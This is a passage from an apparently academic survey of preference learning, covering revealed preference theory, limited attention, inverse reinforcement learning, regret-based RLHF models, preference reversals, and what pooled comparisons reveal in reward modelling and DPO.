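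The theory is testable because the preferences it infers must not form a cycle, which is a weaker requirement than the weak axiom. But it can infer a preference only when the same person chooses differently from two menus that differ by one alternative. A perfectly consistent chooser reveals no preferences under this model, since she may be choosing the best of all the options or overlooking most of them. The 90 comparisons reveal none either, because removing an option from a pair leaves no choice to observe.

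Even a reversal may not show whether someone prefers the target or the competitor. Suppose she chooses the competitor when those are the only two options, but chooses the target when the decoy is added. The model implies that she noticed the decoy and that she prefers the target to it, but that preference was already obvious. She may prefer the target to the competitor and have overlooked the target when the decoy was absent, or she may prefer the competitor and have overlooked the competitor when the decoy was present.

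Juan Sebastián Lleras and colleagues assume instead that someone who notices a product on a crowded shelf would still notice it if some of the other products were removed. Since she noticed the target on the larger menu, she must also have noticed it on the smaller one. She chose the competitor there, so she prefers the competitor to the target. Crowded shelves can also violate the attention filter, because removing one unnoticed product may make another easier to see.

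Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data mix utilities with perceptions. One way to separate them is to record what a person would choose if she had to stop searching at any given moment. If she searches carefully and switches from Y to W, she has seen both and prefers W.

### Reward learning under limited attention

Developers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers face a similar problem. A 50–50 split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison as

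log odds = default + attention × difference in reward.

Reward here means the utility an answer would have after careful evaluation. The default is any tendency to choose an answer regardless of its reward, such as a habit of picking the first. Attention can differ between pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes that it is constant and that there is no default.

Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first even when most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C's flaws are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. In 30 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 18 times, A beats C 18 times, and B beats C 26 times. B then has 38 wins and A has 36, so the Bradley–Terry model, which goes by total wins here, ranks B first. (The Kemeny ranking would still be A, B, C.)

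Xing shows that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, however many there are. A model that assumes equal attention fits the earlier 90 comparisons exactly, but rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C fit them just as well if attention is nine times as high when comparing A with B as when comparing B with C. If the model also allows defaults, any rewards fit, including some that make C the best. Even when attention is known and there is no default, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find out which of two similar answers is better.

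Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 older votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclical, meaning no single score per model could explain it, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce cycles.

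Response times might supply some of the missing information. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the difference, while a single answer gave almost none. However, the hard questions were hard because the difference was small, so the experiment didn't test whether response times can reveal a large difference that people fail to notice, which is the case that matters most for training language models.

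### When the menu is a reason

People who are neither confused nor inattentive can still make choices that depend on the menu. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing if only one is left in the bowl. If there are two, she takes one. An apple she doesn't take changes her choice between the other apple and nothing, which violates the Chernoff condition. Sen argues that one can't call such choices inconsistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu follows a similar rule.

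Both models of menu dependence can reproduce the guest's choices, but neither represents her reason for them. In the context-dependent model, the second apple raises the utility of the first. The attention-filter model implies that she prefers the apple she took to the one she left, even if the two are identical.

The obvious repair is to describe the alternatives more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one, so a guest who would rather take an apple and leave one than take nothing, but would rather take nothing than take the last apple, has an ordinary transitive preference. But if every change of menu creates new alternatives, no two choices can contradict each other, and the theory predicts nothing. The modeller therefore has to decide in advance which features of the menu may matter, such as whether any apples will be left.

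Sen also points out that a menu can carry information. Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Her taste for tea hasn't changed, but she has learned something about her host.

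## How can preferences be told apart from beliefs and mistakes?

A learner who saw a guest refuse tea, but didn't know that her host had also offered cocaine, would misjudge her taste for tea. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a general objection to revealed preference theory along these lines. He argues that people choose among alternatives as they believe them to be, so a choice is evidence about preferences and beliefs together. For example, Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He chooses death even though he could have had a life with Juliet, which he would have preferred.

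Suppose Ann has to take one of two closed boxes. She knows that one contains tea and the other coffee, and she takes the left one. If she thinks the tea is on the left, she prefers tea, and if she thinks the coffee is on the left, she prefers coffee. Let p be the probability she gives to tea being on the left, and d the extra utility she gets from tea. The expected utility of the left box then exceeds that of the right box by (2p − 1)d:

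| Ann's belief that the tea is on the left (p) | Extra utility of tea (d) | Advantage of the left box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Under the logit formula, Ann takes the left box 69% of the time in all three cases, so repeating the choice would never show which case is true. Attention plays a similar role in Xing's model, but it can't be negative, so it can't make a preference appear reversed, as a false belief can.

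### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Beliefs matter even more when behaviour unfolds over time, because each step depends on what the chooser expects to come next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of such behaviour, for example a driver's route through a city. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total reward on average.

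Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for IRL in 2000 and pointed out that many reward functions fit the same policy. Suppose a woman is in a corridor, five steps from the exit, and walks straight out. If standing still has a reward of 0, walking out is optimal when each step has a reward of −1 and the exit has a reward of 10 or 100. It is also optimal if every reward is 0, but so is anything else she could have done. In a task that never ends, any other constant reward also makes all behaviour equally good. The same total indifference could explain any set of purchases.

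Observing her in another corridor would solve part of the problem. She would walk to an exit 20 steps away if it were worth 100 but not if it were worth 10. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work showing that a learner can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal chooser in enough environments. Adding corridors can never rule out a reward of 0, so the learner has to exclude it by assumption. Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin, much as the margin method did for the jackets.

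People also turn back, hesitate and take wrong turnings. Much later work therefore uses Boltzmann choice, which applies the logit formula to whole courses of action. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / the sum of exp(βr(c′)) over all options c′ on the menu,

where r(c) is the reward and β plays the same role as μ in the logit formula, so a larger β means less noise. Gumbel noise was one justification for this formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from a weaker description of the person, which is only that her average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Among all the choice probabilities that match this description, the Boltzmann formula gives the most random ones. A larger ε means a smaller β.

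### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues use one formula for many kinds of feedback to a robot. To apply it, a modeller must specify the options the person chose from and a "grounding" that maps each option to something the robot might do.

| Feedback | Menu | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
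| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | The path so far followed by standing still, or the path the robot was going to take |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 2 to its owner, and she presses the off switch. Before the press, the learner thinks crossing the rug is equally likely to be worth −3 or 0 to her. Stopping is worth 0. If she minds the robot crossing the rug, letting it continue is worth −1, and with β = 1 she presses the switch 73% of the time. If she doesn't mind, letting it continue is worth 2, and she presses the switch 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the press raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 86%.

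The menu also determines what the learner can find out. If the owner compares two paths that both reach the goal, her answer gives no information about how much the goal is worth. A demonstration does give this information, because she could have shown a path that stopped short of it. Jeon and colleagues also treat the state of a room as evidence, because if shoes stand neatly by the door, someone probably took the trouble to put them there.

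They also warn that the learner may be wrong about an unstated menu of options. If a chair blocked the way across the rug, a demonstration that goes around the rug isn't evidence that the owner dislikes footprints. The grounding can be wrong too. The scheme treats leaving the switch alone as choosing the path the robot would actually have taken, but the owner acts on the path she expects. If she thought the robot was heading for the stairs, her pressing the switch is little evidence of how she feels about the rug.

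### Do people judge results or decisions?

Developers often ask people to compare two short segments of behaviour, such as clips of a simulated vehicle, and train a system on the answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment, and it uses the Boltzmann formula to turn the two sums into the probability of each choice.

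Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead. The regret of a step is the best total reward the vehicle could expect before acting, minus the best total it could expect given the action it took. The regret of a segment is the sum of its steps' regrets.

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination and every move earns a reward of −1. In one segment it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. After two moves towards the destination, the van can still finish the trip with a total of −5, the best possible, so regret is 0. After two moves away, it has seven left and can finish with −9 at best, so regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour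 the first segment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which uses a similar pair of segments, notes that the two models agree in the special case where both segments start at the same point, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance.

The models also treat luck differently. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble either wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better by 0.5 on average. Someone who judges by total reward, without error, prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss. She would give the same answers if a win gave only 9, even though the gamble would then be worse on average, so a learner can't tell from her answers which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when a win gives 11, even in a segment where it loses, and prefers the safe action when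 a win gives 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed rewards may not, even when people make random errors. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. But it changes the van's reward per move from −1 to 1, so the best policy is to keep driving and never arrive.

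The models were tested on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were taught how a delivery van earns and loses money on a grid. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the task left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The reported losses imply that the model based on sums typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of 54%, and the model based on regret 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in sums, people still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's position more.

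The improvement is small, but reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons. Both models did well with many. The experimenters could measure this only because they had told participants what to value. The results therefore show how people judge progress towards an assigned goal, which may differ from how they judge progress towards their own.

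Instruction can also change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, displayed either the sum or the regret beside each segment for about 40 people per group. Each group's answers fitted the corresponding model significantly better than a control group's did. Training people to calculate either quantity had the same effect, with ten people per group. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards sums, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Without prompting, participants already tended to follow regret.

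Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend using such training so that people answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. That could work if people's answers still depend on what they want. But answers that fit a model better can still be less useful. After people were trained to judge sums, a learner that assumed sums did worse with their answers than with the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the fact that sums don't always identify the reward, as in the example of the van that never arrives.

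### Any behaviour fits any reward

All these methods assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. They assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

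For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Here are three explanations of the 90 comparisons, assuming that one person gave all the answers:

| Explanation | Rewards of A, B and C | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| She likes A best and sometimes slips | 1.39, 0.69, 0 | Boltzmann choice with β = 1 |
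| She likes C best and usually takes the worse option | −1.39, −0.69, 0 | Boltzmann choice with β = −1 |
| She doesn't care | 0, 0, 0 | Out of habit, at odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and 4 to 1 for A over C |

All three predict exactly 20, 20 and 24 wins in 30. The first seems the most sensible, but nothing in the record supports it over the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help tell preferences apart from beliefs and mistakes. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest description of the behaviour takes 1,000 bits. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also describe it, once we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than 1,000 bits.

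Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than the shortest one. One combines a planner that lists the person's behaviour with a reward that is always 0. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does and assumes that she always takes the highest immediate reward. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for wine. If that takes 200 extra bits and the absurd explanations take 20, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit makes the realistic one 2¹⁸⁰ times less probable.

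The claim that realistic explanations need so much extra information is the weaker part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with the variety of human biases, disagreements about what counts as rational, and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The length of an explanation also depends on the programming language used. One could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if one already knew which explanation was right.

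Reversing the signs is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Any explanation of a person's behavior can be turned into another in which she wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The two explanations differ in length by only a few bits, so choosing the simpler one can't show whether a beginner who loses at chess wants to win and plays badly or wants to lose and plays well.

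People nevertheless agree that the beginner probably wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which the paper calls normative, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner needs such assumptions too. The argument leaves preference learning possible, but at least some of what the learner needs to know must come from something other than the behaviour itself.

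### Modelling the mistakes

One option is to assume that people make a specific kind of mistake. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its appeal after even a short delay.

Suppose a woman values a salad at 12 and a doughnut at 6, and a delay of t minutes divides either value by 1 + t. The salad bar is 10 minutes from her home, and the route passes a doughnut shop after 8 minutes. Another doughnut shop is 5 minutes away in the other direction. At home, the salad is worth 12/11 ≈ 1.09 and the nearer doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1, so she sets off for the salad bar. At the shop on the way, a doughnut now is worth 6 and a salad in two minutes is worth 12/3 = 4, so she buys a doughnut.

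If she does this every day, a learner that assumes independent slips will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. But someone who just wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. A learner that uses the discounting model can explain the detour and infer that she values salad more. However, it has to give her plan at home priority over her choice at the counter to count the doughnut as the mistake.

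Mistakes are harder to find when they look like a consistent taste, such as a habit of favouring concise answers. Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry model can fit the resulting choices perfectly, so the analyst sees no cycle or other misfit.

### Measuring beliefs

An experimenter could measure Ann's beliefs about the boxes by letting her choose between two bets. One pays 10 euros if the tea is on the left, and the other pays 10 euros with a known probability q. If she is indifferent at q = 0.7, then p is 0.7, and her choices between the boxes now reveal d. The method assumes that she wants the money and that it is worth the same to her wherever the tea is. The first assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but few people would dispute it.

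Beliefs matter in the same way when people compare segments of behaviour. The regret model assumes that people judge each action as if the system will act perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces perfect behaviour with the behaviour the person expects. Suppose a car can take a risky route, which gains 10 if it then drives well and loses 10 if it doesn't, or a safe route, which gains nothing. Two people who want the same thing can prefer different routes because they expect the car to drive differently. Someone who thinks it will drive well 90% of the time values the risky route at 8 and prefers it, while someone who puts the chance at 40% values it at −2 and prefers the safe route.

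Dandekar and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (n = 46 per group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the control group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

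The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The crash may have changed how much viewers cared about safety as well as what they expected of the car. When the researchers asked which skills the car still needed, participants who had seen the crash gave more critical answers. This supports the explanation that their beliefs about the car changed, but doesn't rule out a change in how much they cared about safety.

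Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations to find out which labeller beliefs are best for training. An agent moved around a grid with cliffs, and some share of its moves was random. When none of its moves were random, it scored 7.92 on average if the simulated labellers knew this and 3.47 if they thought half were random. When half were random, it scored −7.36 if the labellers knew this and −8.45 if they thought none were. The mistaken belief led to a lower score because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. Accurate beliefs did best at three of the four noise levels, so Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people typical examples of the system's current behaviour before asking for comparisons.

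### Changing the setting and watching people learn

An experimenter could also open the boxes so that Ann can see the tea and the coffee. Then p is no longer in doubt, and her choice shows which she prefers. This works because we assume that she believes what she sees and takes what she likes. Changing the setting doesn't help a learner that allows every possible planner, because for any set of wants, some planner would produce the observed behaviour in every setting.

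Beliefs sometimes change without an experimenter's intervention. Someone new to a streaming service may try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much she enjoys them.

In their first model, the average amount by which her choices fall short of the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict the best option well by copying her most recent choice. But no method can guarantee finding the rest of her reward function, however long she keeps choosing. Once she watches only thrillers, an observer can't tell from her choices whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them.

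In their second model, she comes to estimate accurately how much she likes each option, but she still chooses by the Boltzmann formula. An observer can then use her mistakes to learn her whole reward function, apart from a constant. Suppose A, B and C are genres with worths of 4, 2 and 1. If she chooses at random for 30 evenings and then in proportion to those worths, the odds of A over C in her record will on average be 1.9 to 1 after 60 evenings and 3.4 to 1 after 330. The effect of the early choices fades as the odds approach their true value of 4 to 1.

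To infer the rewards themselves, an observer also has to know β. Both models assume that people get better at obtaining what they want, which rules out the twin who wants the opposite. That assumption seems reasonable for films, because people soon find out whether they enjoyed their choice, but less so for pensions, where the results may take decades to appear.

### When the procedure changes the choice

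Sometimes the way an experimenter asks the question determines which alternative looks better. Consider two bets from an experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, yet ask for more money to give up the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this "preference reversal" in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

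Grether and Plott suspected that the reversals came from poor experimental design, for example because participants had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. Their 1979 study compared people who answered hypothetical questions with people who played for real money:

| | Chose the safe bet | Of these, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot | Of these, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
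| Hypothetical | 127 | 71 (56%) | 126 | 14 (11%) |
| Real money | 99 | 69 (70%) | 174 | 22 (13%) |

The reversals persisted with real money, and simple carelessness doesn't explain them. If everyone had a single ranking of the bets and made mistakes equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. With real money, there were 69 of one kind and 22 of the other. A learner trained on a person's choices would therefore often infer a different ranking from one trained on the same person's prices, and more data of each kind would only reduce the uncertainty in each estimate.

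Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that analysts should infer a preference only when every choice procedure supports it. They rank x strictly above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the wording, the timing or the other options. Suppose a participant picks a safe bet over a long shot when she chooses directly, but prices the long shot higher when she will receive whichever bet she prices higher. Their rule then leaves the two bets unranked. If she takes each bet over 10 cents under both procedures, the rule still ranks both bets above 10 cents.

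The ranking can't contain a cycle if the data cover every menu. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, then when all three were on offer she would have to choose one while a higher-ranked alternative was available, which the ranking rules out. But the ranking may leave many pairs of alternatives unranked. If one person made all 90 comparisons, it would rank no alternative above another, because each was chosen over each of the others at least once.

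Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also turn a mistake into a ranking. The laptop buyer who overlooked some models never bought W when Y was on offer, so on those five menus the rule ranks Y above W. The attention-filter model of Masatlioglu and colleagues implied that she prefers W.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. In their example, American visitors to Britain look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic from the right, which doesn't mean that they wanted to be hit. Similar evidence exists for the bets. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added direct choices between each bet and a sum of money. Someone who prices the long shot at $5 but chooses $4 over it has priced it too high. This overpricing alone accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, while intransitive choices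 accounted for about a tenth. An analyst who accepts direct choices as the standard could therefore discard many of the prices, and the safe bet would then rank first for those participants.

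## What is learned when many people's comparisons are pooled?

Pooling answers from many people creates a new problem, even if each of them has a fixed ranking and reports it perfectly. Suppose 90 people made the 90 comparisons of A, B and C, one each, and that they all come from the same town. Here are two towns they could come from:

| Ranking | Share of people in North | Share of people in South |
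|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/15 | 5/15 |
| A, C, B | 2/15 | 2/15 |
| B, A, C | 2/15 | 5/15 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 3/15 |
| C, B, A | 3/15 | 0 |

In both towns, 10 people in 15 prefer A to B, 10 prefer B to C, and 12 prefer A to C, which matches the frequencies in the record. But A is the first choice of 67% of people in North and only 47% in South, the two ends of the range that random utility models allow. A is also the last choice of a fifth of people in North and of nobody in South. Additional anonymous comparisons of the same pairs would never show which town the answers came from.

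Letting people choose from all three alternatives would distinguish North from South. Asking each person two questions would too, because 67% of people in North would choose A over both B and C, compared with 47% in South.

### What repeated questions and third options add

Anonymous pairs can't even show whether people disagree. In the record, A beat B two-thirds of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish lasting disagreement, random wavering and a hidden lack of preference, all of which can produce that result:

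| Explanation | How often two people disagree | How often one person, asked twice, contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing A two-thirds of the time | 44% | 44% |
| Two-thirds always choose A, the rest always B | 44% | 0% |
| One-third always choose A, the rest toss a coin | 44% | 33% |

Repeated questions identify lasting disagreement, which is measured by the gap between the two percentages in a row. They don't show how many people have no preference, since people who have a preference but waver could also contradict themselves 33% of the time. Allowing people to abstain reveals that number directly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a survey needs both repeats and abstentions to distinguish lasting disagreement, wavering and having no preference. Their proof assumes that remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second. If people repeat themselves to seem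 consistent, wavering will look like lasting disagreement.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users like long answers and half like short ones, equally strongly. Every comparison of two answers then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use opposing preferences like these to prove that one pairwise answer per person can't identify the distribution of preferences, however many people answer. Offering three options instead of two is another remedy for this problem.

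If people choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, the utilities might be 0, 2 and 4 for those who like long answers, and 4, 2 and 0 for everyone else. Under the logit formula, people would then choose the medium answer 12% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that three options are enough for mixed logit, and Chidambaram and colleagues applied the theorem to training data for chatbots. (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), credits the finding to Qin and colleagues, apparently by mistake.) The theorem assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary freely enough between options, and that people's weights are unrelated to the options they see. Without such assumptions, even larger menus may not be enough, as in the earlier example of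 two populations that rank four alternatives differently but choose identically.

Many pairwise comparisons from the same person would also reveal the weight she gives each feature. But she would have to answer at least as many varied questions as there are features, and describing a chatbot's responses may take a great many features.

### How language models are trained on pooled comparisons

Developers usually train language models on pairs anyway. A labeller sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks one. In the classic version of RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer y a score r(x, y). Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

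−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the one she rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward as the logarithm of worth. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Because there is only one r, the method treats disagreement between labellers as if a single person had wavered.

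Developers then train the language model to give answers with high rewards while staying close to the original model. The training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

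Suppose A, B and C are three answers to the same prompt, and the original model gives them equal probability. The rewards that fit the 90 comparisons are again 1.39, 0.69 and 0. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%, the same shares that the logit formula predicted for the full menu. With β = 0.5, the shares are 76%, 19% and 5%. As β approaches 0, the model gives everyone A, including the fifth of people in North who like A least.

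Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi derive it as follows, where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y|x) is the original model's:

1. Solve the formula for the best model to get the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which is the same for every answer to x.
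2. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. Z(x) cancels.
3. Substitute the difference into the reward model's loss, which becomes −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))).

Minimising this loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If the model is flexible enough, it ends up giving A, B and C the same probabilities as the two-step method does. DPO still assumes that all labellers share one utility function, but it represents that function as β log(π/π₀), so the developer has no separate model of it to examine.

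### The fitted utility follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people have different utility functions, a single utility function fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks alternatives by Borda count. An alternative's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each alternative any score.

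Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students need to know about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, but most of the customers have high incomes. We can add some utilities:

| Group | Share of customers | Utility of an answer about campus life | Utility of an answer about the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | 20% | 0 | 10 |
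| Average | | 0.8 | 2 |

The grant answer has the higher average utility. But if customers always choose the answer they prefer, the campus answer wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Random errors carry some information about how strong preferences are, but they don't solve the problem. If each customer follows the Bradley–Terry model, high-income customers choose the campus answer 73% of the time and low-income customers almost never do, so the campus answer still wins 58% of comparisons. No customer can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, however much she needs the grant, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one.

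Average utility is a sensible goal only if utilities are comparable between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that least-squares regression on utilities would recover the average. In practice, this would require ratings that mean the same thing to everyone, and Ann and Ben's film grades did not meet that requirement.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority, as it did when the bus beat the train. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore comes first, although three of the five people like blue best.

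Blue's supporters could change this by pretending to like red least. Red would then win only 4 comparisons and green 5, while blue would still win 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers who want to influence a chatbot have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Lost detail and unresolvable disagreement

Sometimes no single utility function can reproduce the pooled comparisons. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds of labellers then prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. To match these shares, the reward would have to fall by 0.69 at each step from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, which is impossible.

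Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that whether a reward model encounters this cycle depends on how it represents the answers. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that list, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same reward.

They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest possible loss, which a predictor would achieve if it knew the exact share of people who prefer each answer to each other answer. The difference is the excess loss, and it splits exactly into two parts:

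excess loss = average of D(p‖p̃) + average of D(p̃‖q).

- p is the share of people who prefer the first answer of a pair.
- p̃ is the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the embedding.
- q is the share that the reward model predicts.
- D(p‖q) is the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p.

The average of D(p‖p̃) measures how much detail is lost. The average of D(p̃‖q) measures the loss from disagreement that no single reward can resolve, plus any loss from failing to find the best reward.

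In their three-answer example, the full embedding of answer 1 is (1, 0), of answer 2 (0, 1), and of answer 3 (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first digit, answers 1 and 3 have the same embedding. The averages p̃ are one-half for every pair, so the cycle disappears from the data the model fits. The best reward is the same for all three answers, and the excess loss is 0.057 for each comparison of two different answers, all of it from lost detail. If the model uses both digits, no detail is lost, but the best fit to the cycle still gives every answer the same reward. The excess loss is again 0.057, now entirely from unresolvable disagreement.

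Dong and colleagues prove that, as an embedding gets finer, their lower bound on lost detail falls and a lower bound on unresolvable disagreement rises. They also show that the same split applies to DPO. Lost detail fell and unresolvable disagreement rose as they gave the reward model more dimensions in experiments on simulated choices, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that an embedding can be too rich.

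The conclusion about the total is doubtful. When a finer embedding separates two answers, the reward model can still give both their old score, so the lowest loss it can achieve on the same comparisons can't go up. In the example, it stayed at 0.057. If the total rises, something else must be the cause, such as too little data per answer, imperfect fitting, or their theorem's limits on rewards. The split is still useful to a developer, because a richer embedding can reduce lost detail but can't make one reward function satisfy people who want different things.

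### Remedies and what they cost

Several methods try to do better than a single reward. They need different data and would treat the college applicants differently:

| Method | What it needs beyond anonymous pairs | What it would do for the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Types of people | Several answers from each person, or choices among three options | Train a separate model for each income group |
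| A range of utilities for each answer | An assumption about the shape of the range | Flag the grant answer as controversial, if it can compare enough other answers |
| Nash learning or a maximal lottery | Nothing | Always give the campus answer |
| Response times | The time each labeller took | Favour the grant answer |

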